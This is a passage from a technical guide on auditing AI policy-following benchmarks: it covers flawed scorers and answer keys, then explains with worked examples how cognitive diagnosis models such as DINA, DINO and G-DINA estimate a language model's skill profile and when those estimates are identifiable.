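A scorer can reject a correct answer even when the key is right. The scorer for LegalBench's SARA tax task is supposed to allow an error of about 10%, but it deletes the decimal point before it reads the amount. In a case where the reference is $259,487, it reads "$259,487.13" as 25,948,713 and rejects it, but it would accept "$2,594.87", which is a hundred times too small. It also rejects every answer to the four cases in which the correct tax is zero.

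Fixing both faults raised the number of accepted answers for each of the three language models from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, with no change to the answers or the key. Luna, which had been first by one answer, ended up last.

A smaller fault that affects only one kind of decision is harder to notice and could easily be mistaken for a missing skill. Language models can express "allow" and "remove" in a word, but they may phrase a request for information in many ways. If the marketplace's scorer looks for the exact words "ask for information", it will reject "Could the seller confirm their verification status?" and make a competent language model seem to lack sufficiency judgment.

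Scorers can also give too much credit. One task in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, requires the agent to tell three managers what their equipment costs and whether their budget covers it. Xiao and Cai submitted replies with the right totals but all three budget decisions reversed, and the scorer gave the replies full marks. The official scorer for ConditionalQA, which asks questions about policy documents, leaves a question out of the average if the answer is missing. Counting missing answers as wrong lowered Gemma's score from 58.0% to 47.2%. If a model fails to return a usable answer mainly on hard questions, leaving those questions out will hide the weakness the diagnosis is meant to find.

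### Unsupported answers and open cases

Xiao and Cai distinguish underdetermined decisions, the open cases described earlier, from unsupported targets. A target is the answer in the key, and it is unsupported if the policy, question and case that the language model sees don't justify it. The opposite answer isn't necessarily correct in either situation.

An item can have either problem without the other. The $387 refund is unsupported even though the tax form settles the case. For the chef's knife with a blank verification status, the choice between "allow" and "remove" is underdetermined, but "ask" is supported because rule 3 of the marketplace policy calls for it. If the key said "remove", the item would have both problems.

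Sometimes the prompt leaves out part of the policy. In one LegalBench item, a language model must decide whether Alice owes $24,056 under a section of the tax code, and the answer key has "yes". The full statute supports this answer, but the extract in the prompt stops just before the tax rates. The model could get the item right only by guessing or remembering the rates, so a wrong answer is weak evidence about whether it can apply a rule.

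Identical inputs with different labels clearly signal a problem. In PolicyGuardBench, a language model reads a policy and a summary of an agent's actions on a website, then judges whether the agent broke the policy. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels, covering 780 of the benchmark's 59,997 records. In one pair, the policy says that when risk is high, the agent must get the user's confirmation before opening a products page. Both records list the same 18 lines of actions, but only one is labeled "violation".

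The benchmark's makers had released a stricter version that kept any action record from appearing in both the training and test data. All 279 conflicts remained, and 60 groups of identical inputs within the new test set had conflicting labels. Any language model that always gives the same answer to the same input must therefore disagree with at least 61 of the 11,545 test labels. The summaries may have left out the detail that distinguished the cases, or some labels may be wrong. Since the records don't show which, Xiao and Cai didn't propose replacement labels.

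ShARC, a benchmark that allows follow-up questions, contains a conflict that affects how it tests sufficiency judgment. Two records describe the same person asking about a benefit for Native American students. The answer key lists "No" for one record and, for the other, a follow-up question about whether the person is Native American. The "No" depends on a fact in an annotation that the language model never sees. One such pair among 2,270 development records hardly affects a total score, but many like it would make a test with only ten sufficiency items unreliable.

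### Removing the rules behind a label

Finding an unsupported answer key by hand requires reading the whole policy for each item. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur et al., 2026), a benchmark of how well language models build agents for businesses, automates part of this work. A language model first splits the policy documents into single rules, each with a quotation that can be checked against the source. A language-model judge then receives the rules, the facts of a case and the label, and classifies the label as following from the rules, contradicting them or concerning something they don't cover. It also lists the rules that the label needs.

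The procedure then removes the listed rules and asks the judge again, for up to three rounds. As a control, it also removes the same number of rules at random. A label depends on the policy as it should if it follows from the full set of rules, stops following without the listed rules, and still follows without the random ones.

Srivastava and colleagues report that the label followed from the policy in 59 of 60 cases (98%) for checking supplier invoices, 34 of 50 (68%) for summarising customer calls and 28 of 50 (56%) for reviewing contracts. The contract labels came from an older dataset with broader definitions than the policy's, so an agent that followed the policy closely would lose points.

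These percentages aren't exact error rates. The judge sees the label, so it can justify a doubtful one. The list of rules may also be wrong, and a failure could be the judge's mistake.

When a policy has a default decision, it's better to remove rules one at a time as well as together in the removal step. In the marketplace, "allow" for a verified seller's chef's knife depends on the ban and its exception. If the evaluator removes both, no rule forbids the listing, so the decision is still "allow" and a valid test item fails the check. Removing only the exception changes the decision to "remove", so the item passes.

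### Solving the items again

A judge that never sees the answer key can't rationalise it, but its answers may still be unreliable. In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026), two commercial language models independently labelled cases based on real statutes and company policies. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.47 on one set and 0.40 on another.

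Han and colleagues switched to computing the answer key with a program. They described each case by a set of hidden facts, such as whether a required detail was missing, and the program applied the rules in a fixed order and recorded which one determined the answer. Language models that couldn't see the answer then wrote each case in ordinary prose. Two other models tried to recover the hidden facts from the prose, and any mismatch on a fact that affected the decision disqualified the item. This check was needed because the program only proves what follows from the hidden facts, and the prose might express them badly.

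For a large benchmark, models' answers can help identify doubtful keys. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used answers from 114 AI systems to find items on which stronger systems were *less* likely to match the key. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong keys, according to reference judgments compiled by another language model. Their benchmarks covered preferences, mathematics and science. Policy items carry an extra risk, because a correct key will look wrong if most of the stronger models ignore an exception in the policy. The method is good for choosing which items to reread, but its results alone don't justify changing a key.

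### A checklist for the key

The evaluator should work through these steps before computing any profiles:

1. Trace each answer to the rules. Write down which facts trigger which rules and how the rules combine, quoting the policy. If a fact is missing, record the decision for each possible value. An answer that can't be reached from the supplied text is unsupported.

2. Have someone else solve every item without seeing the key. If a program computed the key, the second solver should be a program by an author who hasn't read the first, as with Zhuang and colleagues' generated items. If there are too many items to solve twice, start with those that have exceptions or blank fields.

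3. Search for identical inputs with different labels, using exactly the text that the language model receives. This also catches contrast pairs whose decisive detail was lost when someone wrote or shortened the case.

4. Test the scorer on constructed answers. Give it each decision in several wordings, along with an empty reply and awkward ones such as "I can't allow this listing", which a search for the word "allow" would misread. Do this for every item type.

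5. Decide which items to correct and which to drop, preferably before seeing how the changes affect any language model's results. After correcting a key or scorer, the evaluator can rescore saved answers. After changing a policy, case or question, the language models have to answer again. If no answer is defensible, drop the item, and report how many items of each type remain. If too few are left to test sufficiency judgment, write new ones.

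## Choosing how skills combine and computing a profile

Once the answer key is sound, the evaluator can compare each language model's right and wrong answers with the Q-matrix. The Q-matrix lists the skills each item requires, but not how a language model performs when it has only some of them. For example, a language model that finds the ban on knives and its exception but can't combine them might do no better than chance on an item about a verified seller's chef's knife, or it might do somewhat better. Diagnosis models make different assumptions about the effect of having only some of the skills, and the assumption can change the profile.

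### The DINA formula

DINA, the simplest diagnosis model, gives no credit for having only some of the required skills. The name stands for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". An "and" gate is a circuit that outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. *Cognitive Assessment Models With Few Assumptions* (Junker and Sijtsma, 2001) describes the model in two steps.

The first step works out the ideal response, η (eta), which is 1 if the test-taker has every skill the item requires and 0 otherwise. If α₁, α₂ and α₃ are the entries in the skill profile and q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the entries in the item's row of the Q-matrix, then

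η = α₁^q₁ × α₂^q₂ × α₃^q₃

A skill that the item doesn't require has a q of 0. Anything to the power 0 counts as 1 here, so that skill doesn't affect the product. The verified seller's chef's knife has the row 1, 1, 0. For language model A, with the profile 1, 0, 1, η is 1¹ × 0¹ × 1⁰ = 0. For B, with the profile 1, 1, 0, η is 1¹ × 1¹ × 0⁰ = 1.

The second step allows for luck, using the item's slip s and guess g:

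P(right) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

With a slip of 0.10 and a guess of 0.30, B answers correctly with probability 0.90 and A with probability 0.30. A language model that lacked both skills would also answer correctly with probability 0.30.

Junker and Sijtsma warn that real slips and guesses may be the least important reason for an answer to differ from η. Bad wording, a wrong row in the Q-matrix or an unexpected way of solving the item also affect the item's slip and guess estimates. If an item has a slip of 0.40, the evaluator should reread it before concluding that language models often fail to apply skills they have.

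### Six answers worked by hand

Suppose A takes just one item of each of the six types. It gets the three that require interaction wrong and the other three right. Every item has a slip of 0.10 and a guess of 0.30.

DINA assumes that a test-taker's answers are independent of each other given its profile. The likelihood of a profile is the probability of all six answers under that profile, so it is a product of six numbers, one per answer. A right answer contributes 0.9 if the profile includes every skill the question requires and 0.3 if it doesn't. A wrong answer contributes 0.1 or 0.7 in the same two cases. In the table, I stands for identification, X for interaction and S for sufficiency.

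| Profile | I: right | X: wrong | S: right | I+X: wrong | I+S: right | X+S: wrong | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.009261 | 0.029 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.027783 | 0.087 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.001323 | 0.004 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.027783 | 0.087 |
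| 1, 1, 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.000567 | 0.002 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.250047 | 0.786 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.000567 | 0.002 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.000729 | 0.002 |
| **Sum** | | | | | | | **0.318060** | |

A profile's posterior is its probability given the answers. By Bayes' rule, it is the profile's prior probability times its likelihood, divided by the sum of those products over all eight profiles. A uniform prior gives every profile a probability of 1/8, which cancels out. The posterior of profile 1, 0, 1 is therefore 0.250047 ÷ 0.318060 ≈ 0.786.

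To get the probability that A has a particular skill, the evaluator adds up the profiles that include it:

- Identification: (0.027783 + 0.000567 + 0.250047 + 0.000729) ÷ 0.318060 = 0.878
- Interaction: (0.001323 + 0.000567 + 0.000567 + 0.000729) ÷ 0.318060 = 0.010
- Sufficiency: (0.027783 + 0.250047 + 0.000567 + 0.000729) ÷ 0.318060 = 0.878

The result is much firmer about interaction than about the other two skills. If A has identification and sufficiency, each of the three wrong answers counts against interaction by a factor of 7, or 343 to 1 in total. The evidence for identification is only 9 to 1, from two right answers that each contribute a factor of 3. The item that needs both identification and interaction adds no evidence about identification, because A would probably have failed it without interaction. Junker and Sijtsma show that, in general, an item is evidence about a skill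 only if the test-taker has every other skill the item requires.

They also determine an item's strength, which is how much the odds of having the skill change when a wrong answer becomes a right one. The multiplier is (1 − g)/g × (1 − s)/s, here 0.7/0.3 × 0.9/0.1 = 21. Real items can be far weaker. Junker and Sijtsma fitted DINA to 417 schoolchildren's answers to nine reasoning tasks, such as comparing sticks A and C using how each compares with stick B. On seven tasks, the estimated multipliers ranged from 0.55 to 1.85, so one more right answer hardly changed the odds. Two of these multipliers were below 1, which would make a right answer evidence *against* the skill. The other two tasks had very large multipliers, but only because no child got either task right.

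### What goes into the calculation

An evaluator has to estimate the slips and guesses from many language models' answers. A common method, the expectation-maximisation algorithm, starts with provisional values and uses them to compute each language model's posterior as above. It then re-estimates each item's slip as the share of wrong answers among language models that have the required skills, weighting each by its probability of having them. It re-estimates the guess as the share of right answers among those that lack at least one required skill, weighting each by its probability of lacking one. The algorithm then recomputes the posteriors and repeats the process until the estimates stop changing. Depending on the Q-matrix, more than one set of values may fit the answers equally well.

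The same procedure can estimate how common each profile is, and these estimates can replace the uniform prior. This is usually sensible because test-takers that have one skill tend to have others. It would make little difference for A. With a prior of 65% for 1, 1, 1 and 5% for each other profile, the posterior of 1, 0, 1 would fall only from 79% to 77%.

Three skills give only eight possible profiles to check, but the 28 skills that Liu and colleagues used for competition mathematics give more than 268 million. They therefore searched for the best profile for each language model, together with the item values, instead of summing over every profile. They chose DINA because multi-step mathematics problems tend to need several skills at once.

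The assumption that answers are independent is more doubtful. On the full test of 60 items, A got nine out of ten right on each of the two item types that bear on its identification skill. The calculation would give odds of (3⁹ ÷ 7)², or about 7.9 million to one, that A has the skill. But if all ten items of a type describe blades in similar words, the nine right answers may come from one thing A knows about blades, and they are much weaker evidence than nine independent answers. Listings for fireworks, medicines and knives, with a policy that covers all three, would justify more confidence.

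### Why three possible decisions matter

A right answer multiplies the odds of having a skill by (1 − s)/g, so its value depends heavily on the guess. The guess of 0.30 is close to blind choice among three decisions, but a note that rules out asking for information raises it to about 0.50. An item that asks for the exact amount of a refund might have a guess of 0.05. Keeping the slip at 0.10, A's six answers would give these results:

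| Guess | Odds multiplier for a right answer | Posterior of 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18 | 99% |
| 0.30 | 3 | 79% |
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 54% |

An evaluator can therefore learn more from the same number of items by asking for answers that are hard to guess. For the marketplace, the language model could return its decision and the rule that settles it, and get the point only if both are correct. But naming the rule may require the identification skill, so the evaluator would have to recheck the Q-matrix, especially for rules-supplied items.

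DINA gives each item a single guess for all the language models that lack a skill it requires, however they respond. For example, a model that removes every knife will always fail the item with the verified seller's chef's knife, and will always pass when the blade is over 25 cm and the fourth rule bans it. So the estimated guess can be too high for one model and too low for another, even if it is right for the group.

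Scoring answers only as right or wrong also loses information. If the correct decision is "allow", a language model that answers "remove" has perhaps missed the exception, while one that answers "ask" may have trouble with sufficiency. Some diagnosis models give each possible answer its own probability. Tan, de la Torre and colleagues (2022) used one in *A Tutorial on Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling for Characterizing Mental Health Symptom Profiles* to check whether reducing five-point questionnaire answers to yes or no had lost information. The two versions' profiles agreed in 80% to 100% of cases. This is only mildly reassuring for policy decisions, because the five questionnaire answers ran from "not at all" to "extremely", whereas allow, remove and ask have no such order.

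### When some of the skills are enough

*Development of a New Instrument for Depression With Cognitive Diagnosis Models* notes that all the usual diagnosis models are equivalent on single-skill items. They differ on items that require two or more skills. The table gives the probability of a right answer on a two-skill item under several of these models. Under each, the probability is 0.30 for a language model with neither skill and 0.90 for one with both. Where the formula allows the two skills to have different effects, the table assumes equal effects.

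| Diagnosis model | Neither skill | One skill | Both skills | Values to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINA | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Reduced RUM | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 3 |
| Additive | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 3 |
| Additive in log-odds | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 3 |
| DINO | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2 |

DINO replaces DINA's "and" with "or", so any one of the required skills is enough. Its η is 1 − (1 − α₁)^q₁ × (1 − α₂)^q₂ × (1 − α₃)^q₃, which is 0 only if the test-taker has none of the required skills. Templin and Henson used DINO to study pathological gambling in 2006, and Henson, Templin and Willse (2009) point to the same use in *Defining a Family of Cognitive Diagnosis Models Using Log-Linear Models*. A person may agree with a statement about gambling because of any one of several symptoms.

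DINO describes the three policy skills poorly, because the ability to weigh a ban against an exception is of little use to a language model that has found neither. DINO does suit *faults*, because any one fault is enough to spoil a decision. If an evaluator marks each language model's faults with a 1 instead of its skills, and treats a wrong answer as the outcome to explain, DINO gives the same probabilities as DINA did for the skills.

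In an additive diagnosis model, each skill raises the probability of a right answer by a fixed amount, whichever other skills the test-taker has. In a related version, each skill adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a right answer instead, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1. The reduced RUM (reparameterised unified model) takes the probability for a test-taker with every skill and multiplies it by a penalty for each missing skill. In the table, that probability is 0.90 and the penalty is 0.577, so the probability is 0.90 × 0.577 = 0.52 with one skill missing and 0.30 with two missing.

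Two more general diagnosis models include all of these as special cases. De la Torre (2011), in *The Generalized DINA Model Framework*, proposed G-DINA, which gives every combination of required skills its own effect. For an item that needs identification and interaction,

P(right) = δ₀ + δ₁α₁ + δ₂α₂ + δ₁₂α₁α₂

Here δ₀ is the probability with neither skill, δ₁ and δ₂ are what each skill adds alone, and δ₁₂ is the extra effect of having both. The log-linear diagnosis model from Henson and colleagues has the same terms but adds them as log-odds. If every term is free to vary, the two models can produce the same probabilities.

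The extra freedom lets an evaluator describe partial compensation. Suppose a policy's exceptions say which rules they modify, as in "notwithstanding rule 1, verified sellers may list kitchen knives". A language model that is weak at identification but reads exceptions well could follow the reference back to the ban. Its probability of a right answer might be 0.55, compared with 0.35 for a model that has only identification. If δ₀ = 0.30, δ₁ = 0.05, δ₂ = 0.25 and δ₁₂ = 0.30, a model with both skills has a probability of 0.90, the sum of all four. DINA would have to replace 0.30, 0.35 and 0.55 with a single guessing probability.

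Identification and sufficiency may also combine unevenly. In the item with the folding steel tool, the correct decision is to ask what the tool is, and a language model that knows when to ask could reach it without being able to tell which rule applies. But DINA seems right for the item that combines interaction with sufficiency, because a language model that thinks a ban always overrides an exception has no reason to ask about a blank verification status.

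### Skills that come in order

Some skills may require others. An evaluator can build this into any of the diagnosis models by excluding the profiles that violate these requirements. If interaction required identification, the evaluator would exclude the profiles 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 1, leaving six. If sufficiency also required interaction, only 0, 0, 0; 1, 0, 0; 1, 1, 0; and 1, 1, 1 would remain.

Allowing fewer profiles reduces the data needed, but assuming the wrong order can seriously distort the diagnosis. With only those four profiles, the most probable one for A's six answers is 1, 0, 0, at 72%. The probability that A has sufficiency judgment drops from 88% to 2%, even though A got the sufficiency item right. This is because A failed at interaction, and under the assumed order a model that lacks the interaction skill must also lack sufficiency judgment.

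There is no reason to expect such an order in the marketplace's Q-matrix, because the items that supply the rules test interaction without identification. An order would make more sense if the evaluator split sufficiency into noticing a missing fact and asking for it, because a language model that asks exactly when it should has presumably noticed what is missing.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Validating attribute hierarchies in cognitive diagnosis models*, propose testing an assumed order with a Wald test instead of the more obvious likelihood-ratio test. A likelihood-ratio test compares how well the answers fit with and without the excluded profiles, but its usual significance thresholds don't hold here because excluding a profile sets its frequency to zero, the lowest value it can have. The Wald test estimates the larger diagnosis model and checks whether the values in question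 are close enough to zero, given their uncertainty.

### Mastery by degrees

All the diagnosis models so far treat a skill as either present or absent. This works for A, which gets nine out of ten items right on some item types and three out of ten on others. It works less well for a language model that scores in between. If a model gets six out of ten single-skill interaction items right, DINA, starting from even odds, gives it a 23% chance of having the skill (3⁶ ÷ 7⁴ is about 0.30 to 1). With seven right, the chance is 86%. One more right answer changes the diagnosis from probably lacking the skill to probably having it, though the two scores are almost the same.

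Neural diagnosis models instead use a degree of mastery between 0 and 1. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies one to language models. For each skill an item requires, the diagnosis model subtracts the item's difficulty from the language model's mastery and multiplies the result by the item's discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A small neural network converts these numbers into the probability of a right answer. The network learns from the data how skills combine, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose between "and" and "or". Its weights can't be negative, so more mastery never lowers the predicted probability.

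A mastery of 0.88 in a neural diagnosis model is how much of a skill the language model has, whereas the 0.88 in A's posterior is the probability of having the skill at all. An operator deciding whether to rewrite a policy's exceptions may find the degree of mastery more useful, particularly if several language models have an interaction skill that works most of the time.

Networks have many values to learn, and SkillEval learned them from the answers of 3,811 language models. In *From Scores to Skills*, Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had only 30 language models and 70 financial concepts. They caution that neural versions can overfit, or learn accidents of the data, when there are few test-takers and many skills. They used matrix factorisation instead, which describes each question and each language model by a short list of numbers and multiplies the lists together to predict the answer.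 Because the numbers in both lists are zero or more, their formula never gives a probability below 0.5, even to a language model with almost no relevant skill, which would make it a bad fit for three-way policy decisions.

A neural diagnosis model seems hard to justify for three skills and a modest number of language models. If many scores for a skill fall in the middle, the evaluator could first check whether it is really two skills. For example, a language model that handles exceptions but not precedence would get about half of a mixed set of interaction items right.

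### Choosing by fit and number of values

Of the 60 marketplace items, 30 require one skill and 30 require two. Under any of the present-or-absent diagnosis models, each single-skill item has two values to estimate, or 60 in total. The two-skill items add 60 values under DINA, 90 under an additive diagnosis model and 120 under G-DINA. Each model also has seven values for how common the eight profiles are, since the eighth proportion follows from the rest. The gap between the models widens quickly as items require more skills. *Two-Step Likelihood Ratio Test for Item-Level Model Comparison in Cognitive Diagnosis Models* covers items with up to three skills. A three-skill item still has two values under DINA, but four under the additive model and eight under G-DINA.

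G-DINA can reproduce whatever DINA and the additive version predict, so it always fits the same answers at least as well. The evaluator has to decide whether the improvement is worth the extra values. Two common measures put a price on them:

- AIC = −2 × log-likelihood + 2 × number of values
- BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + ln(number of test-takers) × number of values

Lower values of AIC and BIC are better. Tan and colleagues analysed 719 students' answers to 40 questions about drinking, anxiety, hostility and depression. Five of the questions were each linked to two of these problems, and for those five the researchers replaced G-DINA with simpler formulas that had one fewer value per question. The fit term, −2 × log-likelihood, rose by 3.54, but AIC's penalty fell by 5 × 2 = 10, so AIC fell by 6.46. With 719 students, BIC's penalty is about 6.6 per value, so the simpler version would have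 a larger advantage on BIC.

Tan and colleagues used Wald tests to choose the formula for each item separately. *Development of a New Instrument for Depression* cites earlier work in which this kind of selection estimated test-takers' profiles better than using the most general diagnosis model for every item. A marketplace evaluator could therefore use DINA for the interaction and sufficiency items and an additive formula for some of the others. *An Optimal Choice of Cognitive Diagnostic Model for Second Language Listening Comprehension* adds a useful step, in which people review each item's content and then confirm or change the statistically selected formula.

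The tests are reliable only with good items and many test-takers. *Two-Step Likelihood Ratio Test* compared three of them on simulated answers from 500, 1,000 or 2,000 test-takers. It measured item quality by the gap in success rate between test-takers with all the required skills and those with none. With a gap of 0.60, the same as in the marketplace, all three tests nearly always rejected a wrong formula, but the Wald test also rejected the right one too often with 500 or 1,000 test-takers. With a gap of 0.40, acceptable results required larger samples or more items. Evaluators rarely have close to 500 language models, so they will often have to choose a formula by reasoning about the items.

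AIC and BIC also compare whole analyses, including how each one describes the profiles. *A Multi-level Remedial Teaching Design Based on Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, a study of physics teaching, reports an AIC of 39,938.5 for DINA and 32,673.6 for a more general diagnosis model. But in interviews with students whom the two models had diagnosed differently, DINA's diagnoses seemed more accurate. The published AIC and BIC figures imply that the DINA analysis estimated nearly 28 times as many values as the other. DINA has very few per item, so the rest presumably came from giving every possible profile its own frequency. If there were fewer than about 1,400 students, the penalty for those values would be larger than the whole difference in AIC, so DINA's formula for combining skills may not be the reason its AIC was worse.

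Even an excellent fit doesn't prove that skills combine inside a language model the way the formula describes. *Equivalency of the DINA Model and a Constrained General Diagnostic Model* shows that redefining the skills and the Q-matrix turns DINA into a compensatory diagnosis model, in which one skill can make up for another. For example, a single skill called "identification with interaction" could replace "identification" and "interaction" in an item's row. An additive formula with that one skill gives 0.30 without it and 0.90 with it, exactly as DINA does, so no set of answers could distinguish the two descriptions.

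If the data don't determine which formula to use, the evaluator can compute the profile under several and check which conclusions hold under all of them. The results below for A's six answers use the probabilities from the earlier table and a uniform prior.

| | DINA | Additive | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior of 1, 0, 1 | 79% | 52% | 13% |
| A has identification | 88% | 73% | 46% |
| A has interaction | 1% | 2% | 3% |
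| A has sufficiency | 88% | 73% | 46% |
| Probability of these six answers | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.005 |

A's answers are twice as probable under DINA as under the additive formula and eight times as probable as under DINO. This is some evidence for DINA, but six answers from one language model are very few. Under all three formulas, A almost certainly lacks the interaction skill. The evaluator could safely tell A's operator to work on exceptions first, but should wait until A has answered more items before crediting it with identification or sufficiency.

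## Finding out whether the answers can separate the skills

A's six answers left some doubt about two of its skills, and more answers of the same kinds would remove it. On some tests, though, two profiles give the same chance of success on every item, so the evaluator couldn't tell which one a language model has even from thousands of answers. The evaluator can use the Q-matrix to find such pairs before running any language models.

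A test's answers can be enough to distinguish each profile from all the others when the evaluator already knows every item's slip and guess, without being enough to determine the slips and guesses themselves. It therefore helps to check these two conditions separately.

### Distinguishing profiles when the slips and guesses are known

In DINA, a profile affects an answer only through η, the ideal response, which is 1 if the test-taker has every skill the item requires and 0 otherwise. *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification* shows that two profiles are distinguishable exactly when their values of η differ on at least one item, as long as having the required skills changes the success rate on every item. To check a test, the evaluator lists each profile's values of η across all the items and looks for profiles with identical lists.

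The six item types in the marketplace example can separate all eight profiles. The ideal responses on the three single-skill types repeat the profile (A's are 1, 0, 1), so no two profiles have the same ideal responses on all three. *Partial Identifiability of Restricted Latent Class Models* (Gu and Xu, 2018) proves a related result about whole populations. When the slip and guess rates are known, the proportion of test-takers with each profile is identifiable if and only if no two profiles have the same list of ideal responses. Identifiable means that unlimited answers would determine the proportion uniquely.

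### Determining the slips and guesses

Three single-skill items, one for each skill, would pass that first check but fail the second. Three right-or-wrong answers can form eight patterns, and the frequencies of those patterns add up to 1, so the data supply at most seven independent numbers. The evaluator would have to estimate 13 values from them (three slips, three guesses and seven profile frequencies), so many combinations of values would fit the data perfectly.

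One item of each of the six types supplies 63 numbers for 19 unknown values. That is promising, but a simple count can't settle the matter, because some of the numbers may repeat the same information. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, worked out exactly what DINA needs when the Q-matrix is known:

1. Each skill has at least one item that requires it alone.
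2. At least three items require each skill.
3. After the evaluator sets aside one single-skill item for each skill, no two columns of the remaining rows are the same.

When every profile occurs in the population and having the required skills makes a right answer more likely on every item, the slips, guesses and profile frequencies are identifiable if and only if the test meets all three conditions.

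The six-row Q-matrix has a single-skill row for each skill. Each skill appears in three rows, once alone and once with each of the other two skills. Without the single-skill rows, the columns are 1, 1, 0 for identification; 1, 0, 1 for interaction; and 0, 1, 1 for sufficiency, which are all different. *Blessing of Dependence* (Gu, 2022) uses this same matrix as an example that meets the conditions.

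The test has only one item of each type. Each skill appears in exactly three rows, so losing any item to a bad answer key would break the second condition. The 60-item version has ten items of each type and could lose many of them safely.

The third condition is the easiest to overlook. Suppose an evaluator writes one single-skill item for each of three skills, then adds 57 realistic items that each require all three. Each realistic item is a listing with an exception to find and weigh, and a blank in the record that may be decisive. Every skill now has 58 items, but once the single-skill items are set aside, the skills' columns contain only 1s and are identical, so the slips and guesses aren't all identifiable. The 57 items can show which language models have all three skills, but only the three single-skill items can show which skill the others lack.

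Gu and Xu demonstrate the problem with simulated answers from 100,000 test-takers to ten items. Two items require one skill each and the other eight require both skills. They found two sets of values that fit the answers equally well, down to the fourth decimal place of the log-likelihood:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Guess on the item for skill 1 | 0.199 | 0.321 |
| Guess on the item for skill 2 | 0.201 | 0.046 |
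| Share with skill 1 only | 29.9% | 29.6% |
| Share with skill 2 only | 39.8% | 40.2% |

The profile frequencies are nearly the same under both sets, but an individual test-taker's diagnosis could differ greatly. With a slip of about 0.19 on the item for skill 2, a right answer multiplies the odds of having that skill by 4 under the first set and by nearly 18 under the second. The true guesses were both 0.20, but the evaluator of a real test couldn't know that. Infinitely many other sets fit just as well, and more test-takers wouldn't narrow them down.

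An evaluator who doubts the annotators might want to learn the Q-matrix from the answers too. In principle, this doesn't require more items. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (Gu and Xu, 2018) shows that the same three conditions, applied to the true Q-matrix, are necessary and sufficient for determining it along with the model's other parameters. The smallest test that meets them has K + ⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1 items for K skills, where the brackets mean rounding up. For three skills, that is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 items.

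Five items are not enough. Three of them must be single-skill items, one for each skill, and each skill then needs two more items. Only two items remain, so both would have to require all three skills, and the skills' columns would be identical in those two rows.

A Q-matrix learned this way doesn't name the skills. The answers can show that some items share a requirement, but a person has to read those items to decide whether to call it interaction or sufficiency. The result also assumes that the number of skills is known and that answers are unlimited, so six is a lower bound and a real test should aim for more.

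### When every item requires identification

A test with only ordinary items doesn't meet the first condition, because they all require identification. The table lists the ideal response to each of the four kinds of ordinary item.

| Profile | Identification | Identification and interaction | Identification and sufficiency | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0; 0, 1, 0; 0, 0, 1; or 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
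| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The answers can separate the eight profiles into only five groups. The four profiles without identification make the same predictions in every case, so if a language model can't find the rules, the evaluator can't learn how it would handle an exception.

A fourth hypothetical language model, D, has the profile 0, 1, 1. It combines rules well and notices missing facts, but it overlooks rules in a long policy. D answers one ordinary item of each kind and gets all four wrong. With a slip of 0.10, a guess of 0.30 and a uniform prior, the probability that D lacks identification is 96%, which is a sound conclusion. The probability that it has the interaction skill is 48%, but this figure comes almost entirely from the prior. Half of the four profiles in D's group include interaction,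 and the answers give no evidence for one half over the other.

The number becomes more misleading when the evaluator estimates the profile frequencies from the data. *Non-identifiability* simulated 5,000 test-takers on a six-item test of three skills, in which only the first skill had items that tested it alone. It ran the estimation procedure from ten random starting points. For a test-taker with no right answers, the true probability of having the third skill was about 3%, but the ten estimates ranged from 4% to 89%, depending only on the starting point.

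The fraction-subtraction data have a similar problem. Nineteen of the 20 problems require the skill of subtracting numerators, so the test can separate the 128 profiles without it into only two groups of 64. Overall, it separates the 256 profiles into 58 groups. For a student with no right answers, one run of DINA estimated a 59% chance of being able to reduce fractions to simplest form, while a version that treats the skills as independent estimated 94%.

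The policy benchmarks described earlier also have this gap. SafePyramid's first two levels and DecisionPivot's policy_case family contain some items that need only identification and others that need both identification and interaction. In their work on partial identifiability, Gu and Xu use this same two-row Q-matrix as their example of the collapse. The two skills allow four profiles, but the answers separate them into only three groups, because a language model that fails the plain items may or may not be able to handle exceptions.

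A less strict response model, such as G-DINA, could in principle recover some of this information. If language models with the interaction skill do somewhat better on exceptions even when their identification is weak, G-DINA can use that difference to separate the profiles. Gu and Xu's paper on the Q-matrix shows that general models of this kind don't need single-skill items. Two separate sets of items are enough if, within each set, every skill can be paired with a different item that requires it, and if each skill is also required by at least one item outside both sets.

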